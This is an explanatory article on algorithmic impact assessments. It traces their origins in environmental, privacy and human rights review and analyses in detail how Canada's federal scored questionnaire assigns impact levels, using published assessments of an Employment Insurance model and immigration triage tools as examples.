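# Algorithmic impact assessments: frameworks from governments, standards bodies, NGOs and companies

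## What an algorithmic impact assessment is and where the idea came from

An algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) is a structured, documented inquiry into how an algorithmic system may affect people, tied to steps for reducing harm. Usually the organisation that builds or uses the system carries out the assessment, before the system goes into use and sometimes again while it is running. Most of these systems are automated decision systems, which are software that makes a decision about a person or supports an official or employee who makes it. Public agencies have used such software to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, to rate teachers and to match children with schools.

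A city welfare office might plan to buy software that scores benefit claims for the risk of fraud. Staff would investigate the claims with the highest scores and withhold payment in the meantime. In an AIA, the office would write down what the software is for and whom it covers, work out what happens to a family whose honest claim scores high, and find out whether such errors affect some groups more often than others. It would then decide how to address these errors, perhaps by promising a faster appeal, forbidding staff to stop a payment on the score alone, or not buying the software.

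### Audits, data protection assessments and risk management

An audit checks a system against stated criteria. The system usually already exists, and the auditor is often an outsider. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026), a paper on social media platforms, describes the usual steps. Auditors start from a question, write scenarios made up of user profiles and actions, run them with bots or human testers, record how the platform responds and report what they found. Auditors of the welfare software might feed it pairs of claims that differ only in the claimant's nationality and compare the scores. The result would be well worth knowing, but it would not show how long a wrongly suspected family waits for its money, or whether the office should score claims at all.

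The Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK complain that people often confuse algorithmic audits with algorithmic impact assessments (AIAs), and *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (Watkins, Moss and colleagues, 2021) repeats the complaint. One reason to distinguish them is that a system can do harm while working exactly as its makers intended. *Assembling Accountability*, a 2021 Data & Society report by Emanuel Moss, Elizabeth Anne Watkins and three colleagues, gives the example of facial recognition. An accuracy test may reveal a risk of false matches, which can put innocent people in jail, but it won't show that even a system that never errs can frighten people away from a demonstration. An AIA can include an audit among its methods.

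The data protection impact assessment (DPIA) is a closer relative. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires one for high-risk processing of personal data, so a European welfare office would probably need one for its fraud scores. The assessment would describe the processing, the risks to claimants' rights and freedoms, and the safeguards. But the requirement applies only to personal data. Some predictive policing tools forecast crime by location without profiling individuals, yet they may send more patrols into poor districts, as Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) point out in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*. They add that organisations do not have to make their DPIAs public, and that the process has no built-in role for outside researchers.

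Risk management is broader than any of these and is ongoing. An organisation keeps a running list of what could go wrong across its systems, gives each item an owner and decides which risks to accept. The welfare office's list would include both the bankruptcy of the software vendor and the wrongful suspicion of a claimant. For claimants, the method's weak point is that the office may accept a risk that somebody else bears. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, classes the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards institute, as a tool for showing boards and regulators how an organisation governed a system, and treats impact assessment and audit separately. In practice, an organisation may well run an AIA as one step of its risk management.

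### The environmental precedent

Algorithmic impact assessments are modeled on environmental law. Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) in 1969, and President Nixon signed it on 1 January 1970 (Behimer and Courchesne, *NEPA Without CEQ*, 2026). The act requires federal agencies to prepare a detailed statement before taking any major action that would significantly affect the environment.

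The original text required that statement to cover five things: the action's environmental impact, its unavoidable adverse effects, the alternatives, the relation between short-term uses of the environment and its long-term productivity, and any resources the agency would irreversibly commit. Congress tightened the wording in 2023. Under the current *Congressional declaration of national environmental policy* in the U.S. Code, agencies need to cover only "reasonably foreseeable" effects and a reasonable range of feasible alternatives, including an analysis of any environmental harm from doing nothing. The lead agency must also consult every federal agency with legal authority or special expertise on the matter and make the statement public.

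NEPA lets agencies decide what to do about the harm they describe. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the law requires agencies to make informed decisions but does not require them to choose wisely or mitigate the harm.

The Supreme Court's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025) concerned a proposed 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The Surface Transportation Board, which licenses new railways, published a draft environmental impact statement, held six public meetings, collected more than 1,900 comments and produced a final statement of over 3,600 pages. The statement found significant harm to wetlands, land use and recreation, among other effects, but the Board approved the line because it judged that the economic and transport benefits outweighed the damage. A Colorado county and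 several environmental groups sued. An appeals court threw out both the statement and the approval because the Board had not fully analysed the extra oil drilling and refining that the line might bring about. The Supreme Court reversed that decision, ruling that the Board only had to study the railway itself and that judges should defer to agencies on how much detail a statement needs.

NEPA did not require anyone to protect a wetland, but it gave opponents grounds to sue, and three and a half years after the Board's approval nobody had started building. Reisman and colleagues, who took the act as a model, concede that it has not solved environmental degradation, but they credit it with making agencies more sensitive to environmental values and the public better informed. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026)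 has since finalized the repeal of the government-wide rules for NEPA reviews. *Senate passes Trump-backed permitting bill* (Geman, 2026) reports that the Senate passed a bill to speed up permits in November 2026, and *Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle* (Jones, 2026) lists NEPA reviews among the procedures the bill would change.

### Privacy, human rights and the 2018 proposal

Other fields adapted the impact assessment to their own concerns. Since the E-Government Act of 2002, US federal agencies have had to carry out a privacy impact assessment when they launch or change a system that handles personally identifiable information. They catalogue how they collect, use and protect the information, check this against the rules, and publish the result. Human rights impact assessments developed around the conduct of companies. A firm hires consultants to study how its business affects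 the rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, typically after problems have already arisen. Data & Society reported that, as of 2021, no jurisdiction required companies to conduct one or to act on its findings.

The AI Now Institute, a research institute in New York, applied the idea to algorithms in government. Andrew Selbst, a legal scholar, had already proposed impact statements for predictive policing. The institute's short post *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2018) urged New York City's planned task force on automated decision systems to build its recommendations around such assessments. The full proposal, by Dillon Reisman, Jason Schultz, Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, followed in April 2018. It applies to public agencies and has five elements.

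It begins with a self-assessment, in which the agency examines each existing or proposed system for inaccuracy, bias and harm to the communities affected, and sets out how it will address any problems. The welfare office would write two versions, one detailed enough for experts to scrutinize and one in plain language. It would also talk to claimants before any formal consultation and explain why the software would leave them better off on balance.

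The second element is external researcher review. Reisman and colleagues want agencies to give outside researchers access to a system soon after deployment, for instance within six months, and to keep that access open, because some patterns can't be seen in any single case. An explanation of one police stop in New York would not have revealed that over 80 per cent of the people stopped under the city's "stop and frisk" policy were Black or Latino men. They think that for many systems, researchers could work from inputs, outputs and simple information about the algorithm, without the source code. A public log would record who received access and on what basis. They also warn that without funding, review becomes an unpaid burden on researchers and the communities they work with.

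The third element is public notice. Before it acquires a system, the agency publishes its own definition of "automated decision system", a list of the systems it has or wants, its self-assessments and its plans for researcher access. If the definition is too broad, the agency has to assess even a spell-checker, and if it is too narrow, it can leave out software that allocates housing. Notice must also cover systems that were not purchased. The data analysis company Palantir gave its platform to the New Orleans police for free, which made it less visible to the city council, and the mayor's office let the contract lapse after reporters exposed it.

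The public then comments, and the agency answers open questions. Public comment is supposed to bring in information that officials would otherwise miss. This step was proposed with a failure of environmental review in mind. In Corpus Christi, Texas, the assessment for a highway missed that the road would further segregate a historically Black neighbourhood, and residents won a settlement of several million dollars.

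The last element lets people go to an oversight body or to court if the welfare office hides a system, assesses it badly or leaves a known harm uncorrected. Here the proposal differs from NEPA, its model. A court reviewing a NEPA statement checks that the agency looked at the consequences and explained its decision reasonably. Reisman and colleagues want the public to be able to stop a system that "fails to benefit affected communities", which means judging the decision itself. They do not say what test a court would apply. The agency would repeat the whole process on a schedule, for example every two years, with a lighter update where little had changed.

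Governments adopted the name, but not always the five elements. Watkins and colleagues, for example, describe the version that Canada requires of its federal agencies as a checklist.

### Ten components

A fixed set of questions is helpful because the label covers so many things. Data & Society studied the history and paperwork of five kinds of assessment (environmental, fiscal, privacy, data protection and human rights) and found the same ten components in each. The table lists the components in the report's order, along with the question each raises about the welfare office, and the same questions fit any framework.

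| Component | What it is | Question for the welfare office |
|---|---|---|
| Sources of legitimacy | The law or recognised norm that gives the process force | What obliges the office to do this? |
| Actors and forum | Those who build or run the system, and the body that can demand changes | To whom must the office explain itself? |
| Catalyzing event | The trigger that makes an assessment due | Is it the purchase, the launch or a scandal? |
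| Time frame | When the assessment happens, and whether it recurs | Can the office still walk away from the contract? |
| Public access | Who can read the assessment and its evidence | Can a claimant find it? |
| Public consultation | How outsiders contribute evidence and objections | Did anyone ask claimants, and did it change anything? |
| Method | The techniques for foreseeing how the system will work in the world | Did staff test the scores, or only fill in a form? |
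| Assessors | The people who do the work, and how independent they are | Did the vendor assess its own product? |
| Impacts | The measurable effects that stand in for harm | Does the office compare error rates between groups? |
| Harms and redress | What people suffer in fact, and how they get a remedy | What can a family do when its payment stops by mistake? |

The last two rows look alike, but an office can measure an impact, such as a higher error rate for one group, and still miss a harm, such as a month without rent money.

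Data & Society recommends no particular arrangement of the ten because it holds that no single process suits every system, but it lists how each can fail. Broad exemptions encourage organisations to rearrange their work to avoid triggering an assessment. An assessment can happen before the design is settled, or so late that nobody will change it. Consultation can be a formality, or can require unpaid time and effort from vulnerable people.

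### The accountability forum

The accountability forum, in the second row of the table, matters most for what an assessment can achieve. It is the body or public that the organisation building or running a system must answer to, and it can impose consequences. The idea comes from Mark Bovens, who in 2007 described accountability as a relationship in which an actor has to explain and justify its conduct, a forum can question and judge that conduct, and the actor may face consequences.

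Two of Data & Society's cases show the difference. In 2014 the oil company Anadarko wanted to drill dozens of methane wells on federal land in Wyoming. It hired consultants to study the air, soil, water, wildlife and historic remains, and submitted their findings to the Bureau of Land Management. The Bureau invited public comment and could have delayed or refused the permit, but granted it. In 2018 Facebook, under international pressure over its role in the violence in Myanmar, hired the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility to assess its effects on human rights there. The consultants interviewed about 60 people as well as Facebook's own staff. Facebook voluntarily published the report, but it was both the actor and the forum, since it decided for itself which recommendations to follow.

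Suppose two welfare offices write identical assessments, and both find that the software flags honest claims from immigrants twice as often as other honest claims. One office files the document, while the other must send it to a city inspector who can block the purchase. A manager at the first office would have to volunteer to spend money on a problem no outsider knows about, while the manager at the second has to fix the problem or defend it. Inspection also has a drawback, since officials who expect questions may word their findings more cautiously. Data & Society accepts that voluntary audits and disclosures have important effects, but denies that they amount to accountability when the only people judging the decisions are those who made them.

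Outside forums differ in how much power they have. When the city council of Menlo Park, California, commissioned a study of what a new development would do to the city's budget, residents who disliked the council's decision could do nothing about it until the next election. The courts that hear NEPA cases can undo an approval, though the Supreme Court has now told them to use that power sparingly. A regulator may also require proof of compliance but let each company choose what counts as proof, so that the company in effect sets the standard it is judged by.

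## Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal departments must fill in a questionnaire before they start using an automated decision system. Every answer carries points, and the total gives the system an impact level from I to IV, which determines what else the department has to do. At Level I, the system may decide cases on its own if the department tells people about it and explains in general terms how it works. At Level IV, at least two outside experts must review the system, an official must make every final decision, and the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, must approve the launch.

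The Treasury Board imposes these requirements through its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in April 2019 and became binding on new systems a year later. *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, a paper from the design period, argued that impact assessments lead to better informed decisions and strengthen public confidence. It added that a completed assessment is evidence of due diligence and may limit liability, which gave departments their own reason to cooperate. The Board amended the directive in 2021, in 2023 and on 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the 2025 amendments lengthened the questionnaire and aimed to make systems more transparent, improve testing and hold senior officials more accountable.

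### Which decisions the directive covers

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives five conditions, and the directive applies only to a system that meets them all:

- A federal department uses the system.
- The department developed or bought it after 1 April 2020, or has significantly modified an older system since.
- It plays some part in an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect a person's or a business's legal rights, privileges or interests.
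- It assists or replaces human judgement.
- It is in production. A pilot counts if its outputs contribute to decisions about real clients.

The directive applies even when an official makes the final decision. It covers systems that give an officer a score, a summary or a recommendation, and those that only sort applications by complexity. It applies to any technology, including neural networks and rules that staff wrote by hand, provided that writing the rules took experience and discretion. The guide's examples include software that estimates the probability of fraud in a transaction and software that picks job applicants for interview.

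Departments don't have to assess spam filters or chatbots that point people to government websites. They also don't have to assess software that applies a rule already spelled out in law, such as a minimum age of 18, or that calculates a cost from a published formula. The reasoning is that such software involves no judgment, but a programming error in it could still deny people a benefit.

The directive covers about 97 federal institutions. It does not cover the Canada Revenue Agency, the tax collector, because the agency's founding law exempts it. The Department of National Defence is covered, but the armed forces are not. National security systems are also exempt, though under the guide, departments should meet as many requirements as they safely can. A department that cannot meet a requirement may ask a government-wide review board for an exception. Provinces, cities and private companies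 have no duties under the directive, so the welfare office with its fraud scores would be covered only if it were federal.

### Who signs, and when

The assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme is responsible for the assessment, unless the head of the department names another senior official. Department staff answer the questionnaire twice, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's page explaining the scoring, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. They first answer it at the start of the design phase, to learn the system's likely impact level while they can still change the plans. They answer it again shortly before launch, to check that their answers match the system they built.

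The department publishes this second version on the government's open data portal, in English and French. Outsiders therefore see the assessment when the design is finished, and cannot tell from it what the department changed during the design. The department must review the assessment on a schedule and update it whenever the system's functions or scope change.

The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) shows the old wording beside the wording proposed for the 2025 amendments. Before launch, the responsible official would have to approve a summary of how the system is fair, effective and transparent, and send it to the Secretariat. Departments would have to record complaints, unexpected effects and every time staff override the system, and correct the problems these reveal. They would also have to test for accuracy and human rights violations,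 whereas the old text mentioned only bias and other unfair influences.

The same proposal removed the old directive's requirement that departments release the source code of software they owned, with exceptions for secret data. It also removed the section on consequences. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, as amended in 2023, that section had said that non-compliance could bring any measure the Financial Administration Act allows. The proposal instead had the Secretariat monitor how departments apply the directive and recommend improvements. So the nearest thing to an accountability forum is another part of the same government, and below Level IV nobody outside the department has to approve a launch.

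### How the score works

Answers to the risk questions add up to a raw impact score, and answers to a separate set of questions about safeguards add up to a mitigation score. The table compares the scale in the 2024 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* with the scale that has applied since the 2025 update, as the Secretariat's page gave it in October 2025.

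| Area | Questions now | Maximum points now | Questions in 2024 | Maximum points in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 16 | 27 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 1 | 0 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 2 | 6 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 20 | 42 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 10 | 44 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** | **51** | **126** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Risk reduction | 37 | 65 | 32 | 44 |
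| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **75** | **34** | **46** |

The project questions cover the reasons for automating and the people the programme serves. Under "impact", the department estimates how the decision affects people's rights, dignity, health and economic interests, and the environment, how long the effects last and whether they are reversible. The data questions cover topics such as personal information and security classification. The update added most to the questions about the software. Departments now state, for instance, whether the algorithm keeps learning in use and how it handles protected characteristics. The mitigation questions cover consultation, data quality, privacy and procedural fairness, which includes records of each decision and a way to contest it.

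The level depends on the raw score as a percentage of its maximum, with one adjustment. If the mitigation score reaches 80 per cent of its own maximum, the department takes 15 per cent off the raw score. With R for the raw score and M for the mitigation score, the current rule is:

- M below 60 (80 per cent of 75): score = R
- M of 60 or more: score = 0.85 × R
- percentage = score ÷ 169

A score of up to 25 per cent is Level I, 26 to 50 is Level II, 51 to 75 is Level III, and anything higher is Level IV.

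### What each level requires

These are the duties at each level under the text proposed in November 2024. The final directive numbers some of its provisions differently.

| Duty | Level I (little to no impact) | Level II (moderate) | Level III (high) | Level IV (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Notice | Plain-language notice in every service channel | Plain-language notice in every service channel | Notice also directs people to the published explanation | Notice also directs people to the published explanation |
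| Explanation | General account of the system on the department's website | Also an individual explanation with every refusal or regulatory action | Also an individual explanation with every refusal or regulatory action | Also an individual explanation with every refusal or regulatory action |
| Human involvement | System may decide alone; staff check quality and can override it | System may decide alone; staff check quality and can override it | A human reviews the output and makes the final decision | A human reviews the output and makes the final decision |
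| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

In peer review, qualified experts examine the system and its assessment, and the department publishes their review or a plain-language summary before launch. From Level II upwards, the department must also carry out a Gender-based Analysis Plus, a study of how the system may affect people differently by gender, age, disability, race and other characteristics. Duties at every level include testing for bias, getting legal advice early and telling people how to challenge a decision.

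The biggest change for the person affected by a decision comes between Levels II and III, when the system can no longer be used to make decisions without a human. Level II adds the outside reviewer to the Level I requirements and gives anyone the department turns down a right to specific reasons, including the main factors behind the system's output and how officers used it.

The proposal raised the minimum requirements. Under the 2023 text, a Level I system needed no notice, no staff training and no special approval, and a Level II system needed no special approval either. Departments could also publish a system's specifications in an academic journal instead of obtaining a peer review, an option the proposal dropped.

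### Two systems, 22 points apart

Assessments published by two departments show where the points come from. Both used version 0.10.0 of the questionnaire, which predates the 2025 update. Each form has two scored questions about the algorithm and two about consultation, as on the 2024 scale but not the current one, so the maximum scores were 126 and 46.

The first system belongs to Employment Insurance, which pays benefits to people who have lost their jobs. When new information about a claim arrives, an officer may have to recalculate the benefit. This happens about 300,000 times a year, and during the pandemic the number passed 1.7 million. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a machine learning model that goes through old claims and predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The programme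 closes the cases in which the model predicts no change, and officers work on the rest. They also check a random sample of the closed cases, and recalculate any claim that a claimant asks about.

The model scored 30 raw points, or 24 per cent of the maximum, which put it at Level I. Its mitigation score was 29, or 63 per cent of the maximum, which was too low to qualify for the deduction.

The second system sorts work permit applications from people already in Canada. It consists of two sets of rules written by staff at Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC). The rules pick out routine applications and automatically find those applicants eligible. They cannot find anyone ineligible, and they send complicated cases to officers. Officers check every applicant for other grounds of refusal and make all final decisions. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives the system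 52 raw points (41 per cent) and 35 mitigation points (76 per cent), which places it at Level II. The Open Government Portal lists the assessment's release date as 25 September 2023.

Eight questions account for the whole difference in raw scores.

| Question | Employment Insurance model | Work permit tool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the area under intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation? | No: 0 | Yes: 3 | 3 |
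| Are the stakes of the decisions very high? | No: 0 | Yes: 4 | 4 |
| Do the system's decisions or assessments require judgement or discretion? | No: 0 | Yes: 4 | 4 |
| Does it do something that humans would not otherwise do? | No: 0 | Yes: 2 | 2 |
| Does a different part of the organisation use it than developed it? | No: 0 | Yes: 4 | 4 |
| How long do the effects last? | Briefly: 1 | Months, some longer: 2 | 1 |
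| How sensitive is the input data? | Lowest protected grade: 1 | Higher protected grades: 3 | 2 |
| Does it analyse unstructured data? | No: 0 | Audio and text files: 2 | 2 |
| All other questions | 28 | 28 | 0 |
| **Total** | **30** | **52** | **22** |

Both departments answered "little to no impact" to all five questions about harm to rights, equality and dignity, health, economic interests and the environment, for one point each, so these questions account for none of the gap. IRCC explained that its rules can only approve people. Its tool gained as many points for being built by one branch and used by another as for the very high stakes of the decisions.

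The type of technology had little effect on the level. IRCC's tool uses no machine learning, yet it was rated one level above a model that is much harder to understand. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to parliament, lists the tool as Level II and free of AI. It lists a system for sorting visitor visa applications, which does use AI, at the same level.

Under the rules at the time, IRCC's level required it to get an expert review, post notices in every service channel and carry out the Gender-based Analysis Plus. Employment and Social Development Canada's level required none of this, though the department did have to give the public a general explanation of the model. The department says the worst case is that a claimant entitled to more money has their case closed as "no change". Officers would correct this if the claimant got in touch, but a claimant who never received a notice has little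 reason to do so. The department reports that the model correctly identifies no-change claims 90 per cent of the time, but this figure doesn't measure how many of the closed cases are wrong.

### How safeguards lower the level

Neither system qualified for the deduction. The work permit tool needed 37 mitigation points and had 35. A privacy impact assessment and a plan to remove identifying details from the data would have added one point each. The tool's raw score would then have fallen from 52 to 44.2, or 35 per cent of the maximum, which is still Level II.

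The deduction can change the level of a system nearer a boundary. For example, a system that scores 90 of 169 raw points on the current scale, or 53 per cent, is at Level III. If its department collects fewer than 60 of the 75 mitigation points, there is no deduction and the system stays at that level. With 60 or more, the score drops to 76.5, or 45 per cent, which puts the system at Level II. It may then decide cases without a human, and the assistant deputy minister can approve it without going to the head of the department.

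The same arithmetic moves systems with raw scores of about 87 to 99 out of Level III, and those with scores of about 129 to 149 out of Level IV. Systems scoring between 44 and 49 drop from Level II to Level I, which requires no review.

There is a good argument for some reward of this kind. Keeping records of every decision, letting people appeal and testing data make a system safer, and the prospect of lighter duties gives departments a reason to do these things early. But the deduction doesn't depend on whether the safeguards address the risks that produced the score. Mitigation points for audit trails and access controls count just as much even if the raw score is high because the decision is hard to reverse. A department could therefore drop the human decision-maker because it keeps good records.

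The Secretariat says that carrying out the measures required at a level does not change the level. For example, a Level III system stays at Level III after a department appoints the human decision-maker that level requires. Only a new assessment, where the answers about safeguards count, can change the level.

### Who checks the answers

Staff who do not know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since a safeguard that nobody can confirm adds no points. For risk questions it has the opposite effect, because a department that does not know whether a decision can be reversed gets the same score as one that has confirmed that it can. The provisional level set at the design stage, when much is still unknown, will therefore tend to be too low, and a team that plans its reviews and staffing around it may have to add to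 them before launch. The second round should catch such gaps, but staff must still choose the lowest score for any answer they do not know.

The department that wants to use the system answers the questions, and it can make mistakes. On the Employment Insurance form, staff answered "yes" when asked whether the model would interface with other IT systems, which added four risk points. They also answered "yes" when asked whether the information stays in a closed system with no connection to any other, which earned a mitigation point. As the questions are worded, the two answers can't both be right. Correcting either one would have left the model at Level I, with a raw score of 26 if it had no interfaces, or a mitigation score of 28 if the system wasn't closed.

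More importantly, the department answered "no" to the question of whether the model makes assessments requiring judgement or discretion. Yet the directive defines an automated decision system as technology that assists or replaces human judgement, and the department accepted that the directive applied. If it had answered "yes", as IRCC did for its much simpler rules, the model would have scored 34 points, or 27 per cent. That would have placed it at Level II, which requires an outside reviewer and a notice to claimants.

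The written reasons do little to show who was right. Staff were asked why the effects on rights and on dignity would be small, and they pasted in a paragraph about reducing the backlog and easing officers' workload. They used the same paragraph to answer four other questions.

On its form, IRCC answered that the algorithm would not be "a (trade) secret", but it wrote elsewhere that it may not disclose the rules to the public, in order to protect the immigration system. Staff may have thought the question was only about commercial secrets. The tool would have stayed at Level II, with 46 per cent, even if it had received all six points then available for the algorithm.

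Peer review is the main protection against errors like these. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* (2025) tells reviewers to begin by comparing the answers with the evidence and confirming the impact level. If they find discrepancies that call for a new assessment, they should stop until the department has dealt with them. Reviewers should normally have at least five years' relevant experience and must declare conflicts of interest. The Secretariat suggests allowing one to three months for the review.

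For example, data scientists at the foreign ministry checked a different work permit model for IRCC. IRCC's summary, *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*, lists validating the assessment itself and identifying the remaining risk among their aims.

The department still chooses the reviewers and may pay them, and it can reject their recommendations if it gives reasons. A more serious weakness is that the score determines whether a review takes place. If mistaken answers put a system at Level I, no reviewer will look for the mistakes. The Employment Insurance model scored six points lower on safeguards than the work permit tool and its answers were more doubtful, yet only the work permit tool needed a review.

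Officials knew about some of these problems. Before the 2023 amendments, *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, by Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, listed peer review and the timing of publication among the directive's challenges. According to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*, Deshaies has also suggested that technical staff without a background in law or human rights may be poorly equipped to fill in the form. The Secretariat now recommends a team from several fields.

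### For and against a score

Scoring keeps the burden of review proportionate to a system's likely impact. Few departments would willingly have two outside experts and a cabinet committee review software that sorts routine forms, and if the rules required it, they would probably focus on arguing that the rules did not apply. Scoring also treats departments more consistently, since two that give the same answers get the same duties, regardless of how much either minister wants the project.

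Because the points are published, an outsider can add up the score on the Employment Insurance form, find the contradictory answers and work out which of them would have changed the level. That would be much harder if the department had written an essay concluding that its risks were "moderate". The code is also open, and teams can run the questionnaire as often as they need during a project, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* site. A team can see early on that using less personal data, for instance, would lower its score.

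A department that wants to stay at Level I can just as easily see which doubtful answers would keep it there. Since most of the questions ask for the team's opinion of its own project, it can give those answers without telling an outright lie. The scores are only as consistent as the answers, and the two departments evidently had different ideas of what counts as judgement.

The more basic objection is to adding up the points. The questionnaire puts harm to people and the handling of data on one scale, so a low score for one can offset a high score for the other. The 20 questions in the impact area are worth 52 of the 169 points, or 31 per cent. A system with the worst possible answer to all of them and no points elsewhere would be at Level II and could run without a human decision-maker. No real system would score zero in every other area, but this one would need about 35 more points, from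 areas such as its data sources and software, to reach Level III. A minimum level for any decision with very high or irreversible effects would solve this, but the scoring rules don't include one.

Defenders could reply that the points are meant to sort systems roughly, and that the duties common to all levels, such as bias testing and a way to appeal, protect people even when the sorting goes wrong. This is a fair reply for testing, but a weaker one for the requirements for a human decision-maker and outside review, which depend entirely on the level.

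No score stops a project or opens it to the kind of public challenge that Reisman and colleagues proposed. A system with the maximum score of 169 may still go ahead if the Treasury Board approves it. Canadian departments earn points for consulting outsiders, but the Employment Insurance team consulted none and lost only one point.

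## What Canada's published assessments show

The World Privacy Forum, a non-profit research group, counted 22 algorithmic impact assessments published by Canada's federal departments by August 2024, more than five years after the directive took effect. At least eight were from Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC). IRCC told parliament in December 2023 that it had published seven, more than any other department. In May 2024 it added one on visa applications from spouses abroad.

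Publication started slowly. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* repeats a Globe and Mail finding that departments had submitted only one assessment, the Treasury Board's own. By 2022 there were five. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies, the Treasury Board officials who drafted the third review of the directive that year, gave three explanations: the rules largely exempted older systems, the pandemic had drawn staff away, and many departments may not have known about the directive or understood which systems it covered.

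The last explanation is the worrying one, because it would mean that some departments were using systems they should have assessed. The directive applied to software used to "recommend or make" a decision, and some readers did take this to exclude software that played a smaller part. The officials had meant to include even software that reads the text of an applicant's documents, if the result feeds into a decision.

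All seven assessments that IRCC listed for parliament came out at Level II. Four of the systems used AI and three did not. The system that helps process applications from privately sponsored refugees is therefore subject to the same requirements as the one that sorts visitor visa applications. The Employment Insurance model was at Level I, so none of the eight systems reached Level III, where a human has to make the final decision.

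Other departments have published fewer. The Public Health Agency of Canada (2021) assessed software that recognised proof of vaccination in ArriveCAN, the government's digital platform for travellers during the pandemic. Veterans Affairs Canada (2024) assessed automation for disability benefit decisions, after publishing an assessment for a mental health benefit in 2022. The federal police and the transport department have also assessed systems.

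At least four more assessments have appeared since the World Privacy Forum's count. The Canada Border Services Agency (2024) published one for Remote Reporting, a smartphone application that uses facial recognition. Employment and Social Development Canada (2025) later published one on inspections of companies that employ temporary foreign workers, and IRCC published two, one on facial recognition for passports and one on study permit extensions. That brings the total to at least 26 by November 2025, provided no department has withdrawn one.

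### Why the AI register is so much longer

In the same month, the government released its first AI register, which lists 409 systems in 42 departments and agencies. The register and the list of published assessments cover different things, so the difference of more than 380 entries is not a count of skipped assessments.

The directive covers only systems that play a part in administrative decisions. It excludes software that supports policy decisions, for example, although the Government of Canada encourages departments to follow the rules in such cases too. The register is not limited to systems used in administrative decisions. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, analysed all 409 entries and found that departments use 86 per cent of the systems internally, to work more efficiently. The register also includes early initiatives, but departments don't have to publish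 an assessment until a system is about to go into production. Some systems also predate the directive's cut-off date.

Conversely, three of the seven systems on IRCC's list needed an assessment even though they contain no AI, so they have no obvious place in an AI register.

Some of the gap could still be non-compliance. Internal systems can fall under the directive, which since April 2023 has covered decisions about the government's own staff, such as hiring and security screening. They can also harm people outside government, such as the visa applicants whom officials sort using software. Measuring compliance would mean checking each of the 409 systems against the directive's conditions, and the register contains little of the information needed. The fields that *Bureaucratic Silences* lists include a system's users, status, data sources and vendor, but not its impact level or whether an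 assessment exists.

The register is also a first version. The Government of Canada assembled it from material it already had, including the published assessments, access to information requests and replies to parliamentary questions. A system that no department had assessed and nobody had asked about could easily be missing from both lists.

*Bureaucratic Silences* mainly examines what the register entries leave out. It codes the descriptions for information about the algorithm, the office procedures around it and the judgement staff exercise. The descriptions contain plenty about technical capabilities and efficiency, but little about how staff are trained, when they may depart from an output or how uncertain the output is. Someone whose application has failed can learn from the register that a system exists, but not how to contest what it did. A published assessment is more useful to that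 person because it at least includes answers about appeals and overrides. The study covers only the descriptions, though, and a department may train its staff well without mentioning it in the register.

### Sorting visitor visas

IRCC's software for sorting visitor visa applications has received closer attention than most. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Is This Not Enough?*, compared the department's assessment of the software and a National Research Council expert review with what applicants write on Reddit.

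The system began in 2018 as a pilot on online applications from China, according to IRCC's *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary*. In January 2022 the department extended it to every visitor visa application from outside Canada. IRCC published the assessment on 21 January, three days before announcing the extension.

The software combines rules written by officers with decision trees. A decision tree sorts files through a series of questions, with each answer determining the next question. Here it sorts them into tiers of complexity. If an application is routine, the system finds the applicant eligible, and an officer then checks for other grounds for refusal and makes the final decision. Officers assess eligibility themselves for the remaining files. The system never refuses anyone or recommends a refusal, as IRCC (2022) stressed when it announced the extension.

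IRCC adds in the assessment that officers see neither the rules nor the system's analysis of a file, so the software can't sway them. This precaution is sensible but probably incomplete, because an officer who receives a file with eligibility still undecided can guess that the system did not find it routine.

IRCC's answers put the system at Level II. The department rated the effect on people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", reasoning that the software follows immigration law and only sorts and approves. It reported consulting academics, immigration lawyers and the federal privacy commissioner's office. It also reported bias tests, a Gender-based Analysis Plus, audit trails and a log of staff overrides. But it repeatedly noted that the public cannot see these materials, so readers cannot check what the bias tests found.

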